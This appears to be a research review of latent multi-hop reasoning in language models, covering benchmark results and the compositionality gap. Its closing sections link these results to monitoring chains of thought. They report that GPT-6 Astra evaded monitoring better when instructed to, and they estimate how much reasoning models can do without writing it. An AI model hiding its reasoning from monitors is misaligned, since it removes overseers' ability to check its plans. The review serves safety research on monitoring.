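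The gap is much larger when a model has to recall both facts and answer without writing steps. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on facts about 100,000 invented people, with questions such as when a person's friend was born. The models almost always failed on people in a held-out group, even when they could name the friend and give that friend's birthday separately. *Omanic*'s results imply a gap of about 40% on four-hop questions without written steps, but its questions are multiple choice, so some right answers must be guesses.

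### Two, three and four hops at once

When a test uses real facts, a model may be able to skip the hops because it has seen the first entity and the answer together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" could answer without knowing the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

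Another approach is to join facts that have nothing to do with each other. A later dataset starts with a question whose answer is a number, such as a chemical element's atomic number or a person's age at death, and uses that number to pose the next question:

- Two hops: which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?
- Three hops: what is the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death?
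- Four hops: who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the number of counties in a certain state, if gallium's atomic number gives that state's place in the order of joining?

Few documents are likely to mention both Pushkin's age and a state flower, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the combination. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The dataset also excludes steps that are too familiar to count as a hop, such as going from "the 17th US president" to Andrew Johnson, because the phrase is almost another name for him.

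The models had to give the answer immediately, and a response with any words before the answer was marked wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column shows the implied success rate per hop.

| Model | Steps written? | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Implied rate per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 9.7 | 3.9 | Near chance | 0.31, 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 31 | 7 | Near chance | 0.56, 0.41 |
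| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 60 | 34 | Near chance | 0.77, 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Over 95 | Over 95 | Over 95 | Over 0.97 throughout |

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, so lack of knowledge can't explain the low scores. Without written steps, it did worse than Opus 4 on questions with more hops, so its compositionality gap at two hops must be around 70% or more.

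Accuracy also declines faster than it would if errors compounded steadily. Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score implies a success rate of 0.77 per hop, which would give about 46% on three-hop questions and 36% on four-hop questions. On MuSiQue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a search tool and wrote its steps, and its four-hop score was still about 70% of its two-hop score. MuSiQue uses different questions, but Opus 4.5's results with written steps come from the same dataset as Gemini's and show almost no decline.

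Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 got their scores with prompts that counted from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more text to process before it responds. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% at two hops and 18% at three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns its reasoning off. The test marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but hidden reasoning could still have raised the scores slightly. Near-chance results at four hops make it unlikely that this happened often.

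Combining separate facts is much easier for models than chaining them. Gemini 3 Pro correctly gave the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, 89% of the time, and Opus 4.5 did so 86% of the time. When the models had to use the sum as an atomic number and name the element, Gemini's accuracy fell to 36% and Opus's to 7%. HotpotQA's comparison and bridge questions differ in a similar way.

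### Why unwritten steps are hard

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, some of which supply facts it learned in training. To name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country without writing any steps, the model has to work out "Russia" early enough for later layers to find "Moscow". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites evidence that the higher layers often don't use the bridge entity (here, "Russia") even when the model has correctly identified it. If the model writes "Russia" first, that word passes through the whole stack, and the second lookup can start at the first layer.

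This would explain why models do better when the prompt contains the facts. When the prompt included tables of all the possible facts and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 only had to match names and numbers. It made no errors on two- and three-hop questions and answered more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly. In Detkov and colleagues' test, also with the facts in the prompt, Kimi immediately answered 99% of three-hop questions correctly.

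Even this easier version seems to require a large model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, paired each person with someone else born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would succeed a third of the time. The best models reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

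In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three or four hops. The models could learn to answer without writing their steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. If each extra hop required ten times as much data, for example, four hops would require a hundred times as much as two.

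How a model learned the facts also matters. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could combine two of these facts when they wrote their steps. Without steps, they did no better than chance if the facts came from separate documents, but they could succeed if both facts had appeared together, or if one was invented and the other was a real fact from their original training. Someone who tested only invented facts would therefore conclude that models can't do this at all, while careless testing with real facts would overestimate their ability.

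### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, exceeded the earlier limit of about three hops. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that it answered all 1,000 questions in a multi-hop lookup test correctly without a chain of thought, including those with ten hops. GPT-5.5 got 63% right. If the prompt contained the facts, as the word "lookup" suggests, this result is comparable to Kimi's rather than Gemini 3 Pro's.

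Astra has also improved at combining facts from memory. One informal test lengthened the same question one step at a time, which is close to the cleaner test of depth that MuSiQue lacks. In the shortest version, the model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and give the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description from which the model must identify the city. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and treats counting the letters as a step.

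| How the question identifies Belgrade | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so other questions could give quite different results. Astra might also have skipped a step, for example by associating the Danube directly with Belgrade. Even so, it answered a five-step question correctly more than half the time, while the best earlier models were near chance at four hops on the larger dataset. One possible reason is that Astra reportedly passes text through some of its layers more than once, which would give it another chance to look up a fact.

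### What this means for reading a model's reasoning

Some developers monitor models by reading their chains of thought for signs of harmful plans. This works best if a model can't do difficult reasoning without writing it down. Balesni and colleagues point out that joining two facts is a very basic skill, so if models could never do it without written steps, many complex tasks would also require written steps that a monitor could read.

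Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured unwritten reasoning more broadly in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding. They estimated how long each question would take a person, then found the time at which a model succeeds on half the questions. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They think three minutes may be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation is a test, but is probably too little for complex long-term plans. They don't claim that current models are hiding their reasoning.

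The corresponding estimate for Astra is 8 minutes to an hour, but that range depends on a questionable assumption. Astra answered at least 98% of questions correctly on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to find its limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every task. Without the imaginary benchmarks, the central estimate was 2.5 hours, with no upper limit. One critic objected that Astra might well succeed on about half of real tasks lasting two to four hours.

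OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where it was instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps and partly to its greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks. Astra still seemed to have trouble concealing the reasoning that complex tasks require.

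Multi-hop questions are only a rough guide to what a model could plan without writing it down. The facts needed for a harmful plan are probably more closely related than Pushkin's age and a state flower, and so easier to combine. But planning involves more than looking up facts in sequence. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* therefore advises researchers to move beyond multi-hop questions if they want to know whether they can rely on monitoring.
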